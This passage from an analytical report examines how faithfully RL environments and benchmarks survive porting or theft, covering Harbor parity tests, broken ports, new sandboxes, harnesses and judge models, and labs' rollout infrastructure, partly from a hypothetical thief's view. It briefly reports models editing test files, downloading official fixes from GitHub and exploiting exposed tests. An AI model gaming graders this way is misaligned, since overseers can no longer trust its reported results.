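The pass rule is awkward because noisier experiments pass more easily. The gap for SWE-bench Verified is only 1.8 points, but it is about 2.6 times its standard error, which makes it better evidence of a real difference. The original score apparently came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, which would explain its standard error of zero. A small difference in set-up between the leaderboard and Harbor runs could account for the gap, and 1.8 points would matter little to a lab that wanted the tasks for training.

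More than 20 of the ported benchmarks have no completed parity experiment in the list. CL-Bench, for example, has an approved adapter but no pair of scores, so its port may run well without anyone having shown that it is faithful to the original.

### What matching scores can hide

The port of GAIA2, a Meta benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated apps while events happen around it, passed every check but was still partly broken. All 800 reference solutions passed, and the parity experiment gave 6.0% for both the original and the port. Human reviewers later examined four tasks that leading models usually failed. In all four, the port never fired the event that the grader required, so no agent could have passed. In one attempt, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty notification lists.

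The port has two modes: one runs GAIA2's own agent and reference solutions, and the other lets ordinary coding agents use the simulated apps. The parity experiment used GAIA2's own agent, so it probably never ran the part that failed. The low score also made the fault harder to see. If a model fails 94 of 100 tasks on the original, it will score about the same on a port that makes some of those 94 impossible. Some of the port still worked, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 later passed 38% of a 100-task sample.

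The extreme case is SWE-smith, where an old, weak model scored zero in both the original environment and the port, so a port whose grader always returned zero would also have passed.

MMAU tests whether a model understands speech, music and other sounds, but the port gives the agent only a text transcript, so it can't properly answer questions about a speaker's emotion or identity. The port's score still matches the original's exactly, at 56.6%. The original side may have used transcripts too, since Harbor's rules allow small changes to the original as long as the contributor makes them on both sides. If so, the parity experiment couldn't detect the loss, because it affected both sides equally.

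A port can also match the original's average score while grading individual tasks differently. If it wrongly fails three tasks out of 100 and wrongly passes three others, the average stays the same, and someone who only wants to rank models may never notice. But training uses the reward from each task separately, so the model would be rewarded for three wrong solutions.

False passes are more dangerous in training than tasks that always score zero, because the model learns from false passes. A task that always scores zero, like the four from GAIA2, produces no update under GRPO, so it wastes up to 36 hours of computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false. A rival could find such tasks by looking for ones that no attempt passes, but discarding them all would also remove tasks that are merely too hard for its current model.

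A port can become easier to cheat without any change in its parity score, as happened with SWE-Lancer. The original gives the agent a "user tool" that tries out the software as a customer would, and runs it where the agent can't reach it. Harbor had no equivalent, so the port runs the tool in the agent's own space and copies the unzipped tests there too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 48.4% and 47.6% on the two versions, which suggests that it took little advantage of this access. A model in training might well exploit it, as the models in LEGO-RL did when they edited test files, because training reinforces whatever passes.

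Shi and colleagues found several such openings while building the adapters. Some containers held the correct answers, and some let the agent overwrite software that the grader depends on. Running the reference solutions doesn't reveal these openings because those solutions don't exploit them.

Sampling also limits what parity experiments can find. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks break in the port, a random sample of 50 tasks has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 10 has an 82% chance. Even a sample that does contain a broken task may not reveal it, since one extra failure in 50 is well within random variation.

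Some comparisons are also indirect. Contributors had already ported several benchmarks to the format of Terminal-Bench, the project for which Harbor was first built. They compared each original with its Terminal-Bench version, and then that version with Harbor's. For QuixBugs, a set of small programs with one-line bugs, they used Claude Code in one comparison and OpenAI's Codex in the other. Small errors in the two comparisons can add up, and each agent may miss faults that the other would expose.

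The comparison for SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that reproduce bugs, avoids much of this noise. The original has no program for running an agent, so contributors ran one in Harbor and gave its answers to both the original grader and Harbor's. Both scored them at 20.55%. Because the graders scored the same answers, chance differences between attempts couldn't hide a difference between the graders. This method doesn't test the tools or the container, but it tests the reward much more precisely than comparing separate runs would.

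### Games and physics rewritten by coding agents

Most Harbor ports keep the original software and put a new layer around it. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) instead had a coding agent rewrite environments to make them faster. It rewrote them in Rust, a fast general-purpose language, or JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once on a graphics chip.

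The five environments are games and a physics simulation for small neural networks, not sandboxes for language models. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a cheap model Google released in December 2025.

| Environment | Translation | Lines in the original | Cost of the agent | Agent iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Boy emulator | C and Python to Rust | About 26,000 | $0.43 | 72 |
| Pokémon battle simulator | TypeScript to JAX | Over 100,000 | About $6 | 63 |
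| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | MuJoCo physics engine to JAX | 245 | $3.26 | 20 |
| Pokémon card game | Rules from the web to Python, then to JAX | 29,000 (Python version) | $4.98 | 51 |
| Pong | C to Rust and JAX | 225 | $0.05 | 13 |

These costs are very low, but they cover only the agent, not the work of the people who chose the environments, wrote the prompts and designed the tests. The $6 figure for the Pokémon battle simulator is extrapolated from five of its roughly 30 modules, and the translation omits some modules for rare rules. HalfCheetah's 245 lines also understate the work, because the agent had to reproduce parts of the physics engine behind them.

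Karten and colleagues checked each translation at four levels:

1. Component tests check one part at a time. In HalfCheetah, for instance, the table of numbers that describes how the robot's mass resists motion must be symmetric.
2. Interaction tests check that parts work together.
3. Rollout comparisons play 100 episodes in both versions with the same random numbers and the same actions. Observations, rewards and endings must match at every step, exactly in the games and to within 0.001 in HalfCheetah.
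4. Policy transfer trains a program to act in one version and then measures its performance in both. The team does this in each direction.

If a test fails at any level, the agent goes back and fixes the code. The smaller tests matter because a mismatch in a whole episode doesn't show where the error is. With only rollout comparisons for HalfCheetah, the agent went through 42 iterations without producing a working version. It couldn't locate errors such as a force with the wrong sign and kept rewriting other parts of the code. With tests at all levels, it finished in five iterations for $0.82. Pong is simple enough that the difference was small, at 15 iterations against 13.

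In the Pokémon battle simulator, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests 24% and rollout comparisons 8%. A programmer who knows the rules can write many component tests from the source code without running the original. Someone with only the code could therefore probably find most of the bugs, but would miss some that show up only when the two versions are run side by side.

For policy transfer, the team used an equivalence test, which is stricter in principle than Harbor's comparison of averages. The team picks a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference it will ignore. The test must then reject both the possibility that the true difference is $-\Delta$ or lower and the possibility that it is $+\Delta$ or higher. Noise makes this test harder to pass but makes Harbor's easier. With a margin of two points, FrontierCS would fail.

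In Pong, policies trained in the JAX version scored 28.23 there and 28.22 in the original, well within the margin of 1.0. In HalfCheetah, policies trained in the JAX version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version. The paper marks this as equivalent, but the difference of 107 exceeds the margin of 100. An equivalence test can't pass when the measured difference is outside the margin, so equivalence is unproven for HalfCheetah policies moved from the JAX version to the reference version.

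In the Pokémon battle simulator, policies performed equally well in the original and the translation, but those trained in the translation were better players. Policies trained in the original won 31.3% of their games in both versions, and policies trained in the translation won 40.6% in both. The matching win rates are good evidence that the two versions follow the same rules. Training runs about 22,000 times faster in the translation, so more practice may be the reason its policies played better.

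The card game is the closest of the five to a stolen suite. Its Python version was private, so the model behind the agent couldn't have memorised it from public code. The agent translated it for about $5. An early attempt used the rules of a different card game, and the tests caught this. But the tests compare the JAX version with the team's own Python version, not with the commercial game, so if the team misread a rule on the web, both versions would share the mistake and the tests would still pass.

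Karten and colleagues note that their method works best when an environment behaves reproducibly, divides into clear modules and has a fixed-size state. Calls to outside services are harder to handle. They also say that a stronger policy may reach situations that earlier policies never did and reveal new differences. A rival's model might likewise run into a fault only after weeks of training.

A thief would rarely need to translate a task's software into another language. A bug-fix task already comes with its software in a container, so a model can train on DeepChem without a Rust version. The study is more relevant to missing pieces around the tasks, such as a harness or a simulated service. If agents can translate 29,000 lines of private game code for a few dollars, they can probably adapt a harness whose source code the thief has. The experiments didn't test whether agents can rebuild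 a service from only its visible behavior.

### What a thief could check

A rival that has copied everything needed to run a suite can use its copy as the original in an ordinary parity experiment, without the victim's help. It can start the containers with the stolen harness and collect scores, then connect the same tasks to its own training stack and compare the results.

Porting is difficult when the copy is partial. If the harness, a simulated service or the judge model is missing, the rival has to replace it and can't compare the replacement with the original part. Harbor's contributors could usually run the original environment and could propose fixes to its authors. The rival can do neither, but it can still use several weaker checks.

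| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run reference solutions and empty attempts | Reference solutions, or a model that can write them | Wrong scores for partial or unusual solutions |
| Regrade old attempts | Stored rollouts with their scores | Faults in the tools or events during an attempt |
| Test each component | Source code and an idea of how it should behave | Faults that appear only when parts interact |
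| Run a parity experiment | A working original, or a recorded score for a model and harness the rival can use | Errors that cancel out, and tasks outside the sample |
| Transfer a trained policy | A working original and the means to train | Situations the policy never reaches |
| Read attempts and judge their scores | Human reviewers or a capable model | Differences from the original that look reasonable |

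Missing reference solutions are a minor obstacle. When a public benchmark has none, Harbor tells contributors to build them with AI help, starting from agents' successful attempts. A rival lab could do the same with its own model, except on tasks the model can't yet solve.

The rival can check a port directly against recorded scores only if it can repeat the run. The SWE-bench Verified comparison worked because the contributors had access to both the model and the agent. Stolen files might include a pass rate for every task, but if the rates came from the victim's unreleased model, the rival can't run that model on the port. It could still compare how the tasks rank by difficulty. If tasks that were easy for the victim's model are impossible for a similar model on the port, something has probably broken.

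Money is unlikely to stop a lab from comparing a port with the original. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on about 300,000 attempts in their main evaluation, or roughly a dollar each. At that price, running 100 tasks three times on each side costs about $600. Reliably detecting a two-point gap takes up to about 10,000 attempts per side, or around $20,000 in total, which a lab that can train on a large suite can afford many times over. But the lab can't buy a copy of the missing original, which it needs for the comparison.

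A rival that steals reinforcement learning environments may not need to reproduce them exactly. A benchmark port has to match the original so that people can compare published scores, but a training port only has to give sensible rewards. If the original grader wrongly rejects patches without a final newline, a port that fixes this fault is better for training than one that reproduces it.

Auditing attempts at the tasks tests the rewards directly, without needing the original environment for comparison. Shi and colleagues ran such an audit while selecting difficult tasks for a new benchmark. They started with 1,311 tasks that three leading models passed at most a third of the time. An AI auditor read each task's instructions, its tests and two to four of the attempts, looking for graders that checked for requirements missing from the instructions. This reduced the list to 307 tasks, which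 14 human reviewers then examined. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Many of these faults came from the original benchmarks, but the review also found the missing events in GAIA2, which the parity experiment had not detected.

The AI auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on 89% of a 74-task sample and never accepted a task that Claude rejected. A rival could run the same kind of audit on a stolen suite, probably with a better model. Fourteen people can review 307 tasks, but for a suite of several hundred thousand, the rival would have to trust the model's verdict on nearly all of them.

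## Experiments that change the sandbox, the harness or the judge model

A rival with a stolen suite would run the tasks in its own sandboxes, and often with its own harness and judge model. Several research groups have replaced one of these parts at a time and measured how much the scores changed.

Part of any change in score is due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the bug-fix benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when the setup stays the same. If a score shifts by three points under a new harness, the harness may have had no effect.

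### Faults and drift in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs such as compiling old software or setting up a server. People and AI models reviewed the 89 tasks in version 2.0 before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark, found defects in 28 tasks and released the repairs as version 2.1. They then ran 19 agents, each a pairing of a model with a harness, on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, though the two weakest agents scored slightly lower. The rankings barely changed. No agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means identical order.

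The audit found three kinds of defect, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had dependency drift, and eight had too little time, memory or processing power, or some other fault in the environment. Buchanan and colleagues list pass rates for each repaired task, averaged across agents, which makes it possible to separate drift from the rest:

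| Defects in the task | Tasks | Average pass rate before repair | Average pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% |
| Drift, and instructions that disagree with the tests | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| No drift | 16 | 28.9% | 50.5% |

Repairing drift alone didn't raise scores. Almost half of the fall in the first row comes from one task, where a broken build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong ones. In four of the other seven tasks, the team repaired only the reference solution, which agents never see, so the small changes there are probably due to chance.

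Most of the gain came from fixing faulty graders. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mainly because the new tests accept valid solutions that the old ones rejected. These five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates, and none of them had drifted. A thief would copy faults like these along with the tasks, but they would have hurt the victim's own training too.

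The stable ranking is weak evidence about training, because the fault hardly affects a ranking when nearly every agent loses the same task. The average pass rate on one of the five tasks, polyglot-c-py, went from 5% to 80%. With groups of eight attempts, a model that passes 5% of the time gets an update from only about a third of its groups, compared with about five in six at 80%. In many of the groups that produce an update at 5%, the trainer would reward the one attempt that happened to satisfy the faulty test and push the model away from valid solutions. In the audit's ICML abstract, Buchanan, Linderman and Re estimate that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts at the changed tasks went on work that proved solvable in version 2.1.

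Different teams found drift in different tasks. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a developer's own runs of the benchmark, lists nine tasks that the developer repaired for drift, but only four of them are among the twelve in the audit. Labelling may explain some of the difference, but drift also depends on when a task runs and which outside servers it can reach.

### Why an image can work when its recipe fails

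A build recipe is a list of commands, many of which download something. If a recipe installs a package without naming a version, it gets whichever version is current on the day of the build, and a newer version may have renamed a function that the task's tests call. If the package's owner has withdrawn it, the build fails. A finished container image already contains the installed files, so it can start without downloading them.

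Shi and colleagues repeatedly ran into broken builds, unpinned versions and packages that were no longer available while porting benchmarks to Harbor. They advise benchmark authors to pin every dependency to an exact version and publish a container with the whole evaluation pipeline. Pinning protects against changed packages but not deleted ones. If a package has been deleted, the thief would need the container image or a private copy of the package.

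An environment can drift even if it comes with a ready-made image. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with pinned images, but its tasks had internet access, so anything an agent or test script downloaded during an attempt could still change, according to the release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The audit therefore probably understates how much would break for someone who had only the recipes.

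Drift is fairly easy to detect if the stolen files include reference solutions. Every case of drift in the audit broke the reference solution or its grading, so Buchanan and colleagues could find it by rerunning the solutions. Cheap AI auditors that read the task files were much worse at detecting drift. Their agreement with each other on drift was only 0.21 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rerunning can still miss drift that breaks another valid solution but not the reference solution.

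Internet access also affects cheating. When Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, first ran SWE-bench Verified with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. This caused a problem for OpenCode, one of their harnesses, because its search tools download a program the first time they run, so Liu and Han installed the program beforehand.

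Images are much larger than recipes. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 security holes in C and C++ programs, the model must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. Grading each task requires two images. Shi and colleagues put the 3,014 images at roughly 10 terabytes, or 3.3 gigabytes each. Copying them at one gigabit per second would take about 22 hours. Because of the size, the Harbor contributors checked reference solutions for only 10 tasks. By comparison, the team's public archive of 793,698 recorded attempts at various benchmarks takes up about 340 gigabytes.

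CyberGym is probably an extreme case, and images built on the same base can share files. But recipes are short text files, so a thief who had little time or wanted to avoid notice might take only those. They are also the files most exposed to drift. Building images from recipes at scale also runs into download limits at public registries, as both Shi and colleagues and the Laguna developers found. Shi and colleagues built the largest images once and published them to a registry to deal with these limits.

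### Time, memory and processors

A task's time, memory and processor limits can cause wrong scores even if the software is identical. Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set these limits based on their own use, and some were too tight for the reference solution or the grader. In version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need.

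That margin gives a known solution enough time to finish, but a model may take a longer route. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 timed out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI.

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they seemed to need, then used the models' behavior to choose limits that wouldn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The same release fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including two that every current model always solved.

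Terminal-Bench also introduced a rule for which old results remain valid after a change. If the maintainers change a task's prompt, tools or resources, users must run the agents again. If only the grader changes, they can regrade stored attempts. Results stay valid if the maintainers only edit documentation or pin a dependency. Under this rule, a rival couldn't use the victim's old rollouts to check a sandbox with different resources.

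Time limits are particularly hard to carry over because whether an attempt finishes in time depends on the speed of the whole training stack. A 50-minute limit that is generous with the victim's sampler could be too short with one that generates text half as fast. Correct but slow attempts would then score zero, and training would favour quick solutions over careful ones. The rival can raise the limit, but this keeps sandboxes busy for longer. Eight hours per task is practical for a benchmark, but a training run with millions of rollouts probably needs a shorter limit.

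### A different harness around the same model

Shi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of models and harnesses. They ran 8 models on 54 benchmarks, each in a simple common harness called Terminus-2 and in its maker's own harness (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's, Gemini CLI for Google's). They then fitted this formula to the scores:

$$\text{score} = \text{baseline} + \text{model effect} + \text{harness effect} + \text{benchmark effect} + \text{noise}$$

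Model effects span 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, from GPT-5 nano at the bottom to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. Harness effects span 0.087, from Terminus-2 to Codex. The model range is 5.2 times the harness range, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness.

The ratio depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The sample includes GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model. The effects for the three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, span only 0.106, barely more than the harness effects. The formula also assumes that a harness helps or hurts every model equally, but the team's later test on 82 difficult tasks suggests that the effect varies by model. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, passed 6.1% in Claude Code and 8.5% in Terminus-2. The Kimi difference is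 only two tasks, so it could easily be chance.

Other studies report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results in which only the harness changed. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% in SWE-agent, a harness designed for software work, to 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which the same model's scores on an assistant benchmark differed by up to 28 points between harnesses.

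Much of this spread may come from how well someone connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. This is probably the most useful result here for judging how well a stolen environment would transfer, because an outsider's first adapter is likely to be minimal. A lab that expected 70% and got 19% would at least know that something was wrong.

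Speed explains another part of the gap between harnesses. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times as long per task, GPT-5.4's gap closed and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank to about 5 points. The models could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus-2 but needed more time.

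A harness may also need software that the container lacks. The Chinese AI company Z.ai adapted the Terminal-Bench 2.0 images to Claude Code, partly by installing a package of system utilities whose absence had crashed the agent. Buchanan and colleagues report that the environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. That 5.5-point gain is no bigger than some differences between identical runs, but the missing package was clearly a defect regardless of its effect on the score.

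Liu and Han's own experiment is the most careful of these because it includes repeat runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness reversed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

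The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex and likewise found that which harness did better depended on the model.

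An average over several models can hide how much one model's score depends on the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules in five harnesses, whose averages all fell between 87.3% and 92.1%. But one Qwen model ranked first of four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and last when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). Each combination of model and harness was tested on 156 cases, so the evidence for such differences between models is only suggestive.

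It isn't clear whether stronger models depend less on the harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that advanced harnesses help weaker models more than stronger ones on SWE-bench Verified. Starace had predicted the same pattern but found the opposite on harder questions, where the strongest model gained the most.

A rival could therefore probably replace a stolen harness with a mature one of its own and lose little performance, provided that it connects the new harness properly and allows enough time. It may prefer its own harness anyway if its model will use that harness after training. However, these studies all test finished models, and training in one harness and then testing in another is a harder case.

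### A different judge with the same scoring guide

Tests can't grade a medical answer or an essay well, so labs often give a judge model a rubric (a written scoring guide) and use the judge's rating as the reward. A thief who copied the rubric but not a private judge model would have to use another model.

Judge models can disagree considerably over the same text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had two judges, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grade the same answers from eleven models. The judges ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but one judge gave a model 33.7 points and the other gave it 54.1. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate judges with reference judgments on 40 medical answers. The best candidate's average correlation with the reference judgments was 0.714.

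Even the original judge model can grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. In *RAR^2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash each graded the same 100 answers four times, and none was fully consistent.

A judge that is merely stricter can leave training unchanged. GRPO only compares attempts within a group, so taking the same amount off every score has no effect. A new judge does harm if it prefers different answers. In this invented example, four answers to one question go to three judges:

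| | Original judge | Stricter judge | Judge with other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Answer C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Answer D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Advantage of answer A | +1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Advantage of answer B | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |

A rival who compared average scores would reject the stricter judge, even though it trains the model exactly as before, and accept the one that rewards a different answer. Comparing how two judges rank several answers to the same question would work better.

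In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges, keeping the scoring guides and the judges' instructions fixed. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the five trained versions scored 0.296 to 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. On difficult science questions, the five versions scored 0.345 to 0.406.

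The model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge scored highest on HealthBench, but GPT-4o mini also graded that test, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with an unrelated judge and got similar rankings.

The choice of judge also affected how long the trained model's answers were. With a 4,000-character limit, 4.2% of the untrained model's answers reached the limit, compared with 16.3% after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b. Under that limit, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, although it had outscored the untrained model when longer answers were allowed. A rival that changed the judge might therefore get a model that scores respectably but has an unwanted habit, such as writing overly long answers.

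*QUBRIC* (2026) found less sensitivity to the choice of judge. Training with three different judges, including one with 32 billion parameters and another with 235 billion, produced models of similar quality, all much better than the starting model. The QUBRIC team designed its questions and scoring guides together, which may have left less to the judge's discretion and could explain the result. If so, a precise scoring guide would be worth more to a thief than a vague one. The judges still differed in that Claude Sonnet rewarded longer answers.

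The most accurate judge isn't necessarily the best one for training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed only the judge and found that one built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained a better model than a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts. The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't fully predict these results. Some larger judges gave nearly every attempt a score close to the limit of the scale, which left GRPO little difference between scores to learn from.

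Graders that only run tests avoid most of these problems. With the same files and software versions, a test normally gives the same result at both labs, as it did when Harbor's contributors sent identical SWT-Bench answers to two graders. Exceptions include tests that measure running time or call an outside service. A copied test still has its original faults, as Terminal-Bench shows, but a substitute judge model introduces new ones.

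Training can make a judge's faults worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. Before training, 27.5% of all the physician-written criteria for good answers were marked as met by the related judge but unmet by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, the share was 44% to 46%. The model had apparently learned to write answers that met more criteria according to one family of judges but not the other. A rival that compared its judge with the victim's only at the start could miss this growing disagreement, so it would have to repeat the comparison during training.

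A second judge can help even if the original judge is unavailable. Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of two judges and removed the roughly 5% of medical answers on which they disagreed most. This raised the trained model's HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the best single-judge result.

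## Technical reports on the systems labs run their environments on

A rival with working images, a harness and a judge model still has to run thousands of tasks at once and turn the results into training data. In 2025 and 2026, several developers published reports on the systems they use for this. The reports help distinguish what would come with a stolen suite from what the rival must supply.

The developers chose what to publish, and they mostly describe general infrastructure. They give few details about the code of individual environments, which may contain shortcuts that work only inside the company. The environment code at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could depend far more or less on internal systems than the code in these reports does.

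### Sandboxes by the hundred thousand

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the service that has run DeepSeek's reinforcement learning sandboxes since its V3.2 model. The service can fit thousands of sandboxes on one server because each is mostly idle while the model writes its next message. About 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity requested for them.

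*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers Anyrun, a similar service at Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) gives figures for the one at the Chinese lab Moonshot, and *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), about a model that operates phones, desktops and browsers, gives figures for Alibaba's.

| Developer | Sandboxes at once | Other measures of size |
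|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 380,000 in one unit of 160 servers | Over 5,000 starts a second, about 3 million sandboxes a day |
| Cursor | Hundreds of thousands per cluster | Over 500 starts a second per cluster |
| Amazon | 11,858 at peak | Median delay of 2 milliseconds for a command that does nothing |
| Moonshot | Over 10,000 | Over 25,000 container images |
| Alibaba | Up to 10,000 | Over 100 physical phones and 150 apps, in addition to the sandboxes |

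A job can wait a long time for all its sandboxes even when the start rate is high. Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten servers. The whole job took over 60 minutes when each server downloaded complete images first, and about 35 minutes when containers fetched pieces of their images as needed, the same as when every image was already on the server. Containers in their samples read only 4% to 13% of the data in their images, so most of a full download goes unused.

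A rival can build or rent its own sandbox service, so it doesn't need the victim's. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes one built from Harbor and E2B, a publicly available sandbox runtime. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, uses its own private cloud, but according to *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), that cloud starts Docker environments, the most common container type. Amazon's service runs unmodified task images by attaching a small helper program to each.

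The choice of service affects speed, but probably not enough to stop a rival. Yan and colleagues measured a median delay of 203.5 milliseconds per command in the slowest open-source alternative they report. That would add about 20 seconds to an attempt with 100 commands, while the median container at DeepSeek lasts 17.4 minutes.

DeepSeek also sends some tasks to rented cloud machines when its own servers are more than 80% full. The tasks run there unchanged, but DeepSeek first had to install its own container software on those machines and copy 30 terabytes of image data to the cloud. Those images cover 70% of its container tasks, and the rest stay on its own servers. Moving the tasks was therefore mostly a storage problem, although DeepSeek's engineers had the advantage that they already knew both systems.

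The full library is much larger. In one week, DeepSeek's sandboxes used 11,268 base images and 155,761 task workspaces, totaling about 134 terabytes. Copying that much at one gigabit per second would take about 12 days.

### One rollout from request to update

DeepSeek's report is most detailed on the early steps of a rollout. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, who built an open training framework at Salesforce, cover grading and the handover to the trainer. Together, the two reports give this sequence for a bug-fix task:

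1. The training framework requests a sandbox. DeepSeek's sample request, apparently for a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, names a container image and asks for four processor cores and 4,096 megabytes of memory. It allows downloads from the main Python package index but not from npm, the JavaScript equivalent.
2. The sandbox service picks a few suitable servers at random and chooses the least busy. That server combines a base image (the operating system), a workspace (the task's code) and toolkits (such as the harness) into one file system.
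3. The harness sends the conversation so far to the sampler, which generates the model's next message.
4. The harness runs the command in that message and adds the output to the conversation. It then returns to step 3 until the model finishes. Files and running programs stay in place between commands.
5. The grader runs the hidden tests in the same container, so the service has to keep the container alive until grading ends.
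6. The rollout system sends the trainer the tokens, the reward and a mask. The mask marks which tokens the model wrote, so that the trainer doesn't also train the model to write the output of its tools.
7. The service destroys the container or, if other tasks use the same configuration, resets it for the next attempt.

A stolen suite would supply the images, workspaces and tests, and perhaps the harness. The rival's own systems would have to do the rest, including all of step 6. The data passed to the trainer in that step is simple. Luo and colleagues wrote adapters for two public trainers. They also ran bug fixing, web research and simulated business apps through the same framework by changing only the task descriptions.

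The speed of such a system depends heavily on scheduling. Luo and colleagues raised their rollout system's output from 147 to 410 tokens per second by letting more rollouts generate text at once, without adding sandboxes or changing the tasks or graders.

Some systems separate these steps less clearly. *ProRL Agent* (2026) points out that many frameworks build sandbox management, tool calls and grading into the training program, so switching to another trainer can mean porting the whole rollout system. If a thief took environments from a lab that used such a framework, part of each environment might be missing or mixed up with code for the lab's trainer.

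DeepSeek had a version of this problem until recently. The loop in steps 3 and 4 ran inside the training job, on the same machines as the model. When the cluster interrupted a training job to give its chips to another, the loop stopped while the sandbox kept running, and DeepSeek had to reconstruct the rollout from a log of commands. Starting with V4.1, DeepSeek runs the loop on the sandbox service, where it can wait for the training job to resume. The company made this change to save work, but it also makes the environments easier to move, since they no longer need the training program to run them.

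MiniMax, another Chinese lab, has a similar separation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a gateway that passes requests from any harness to the sampler and a data pool that stores finished rollouts for the trainer. MiniMax has tested the design with hundreds of harnesses. DeepSeek has an internal platform that checks new environments and exports them in standard formats. Both cases support the earlier argument that a lab with a very large suite of environments needs a uniform convention.

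### How re-encoding changes the tokens

A model reads and writes tokens, which are numbers from a fixed vocabulary, but a harness works with ordinary text. This makes step 6 harder than it looks, because converting tokens to text and back doesn't always give the same tokens.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training framework from Microsoft, gives the example of a model that writes "having" as two tokens, "h" and "aving". The server turns them into text, and the harness stores the word in the conversation. On the next turn, the harness sends the whole conversation back, and the server encodes the word as "hav" and "ing". A trainer that rebuilds the rollout from this text gets two tokens that the model never generated.

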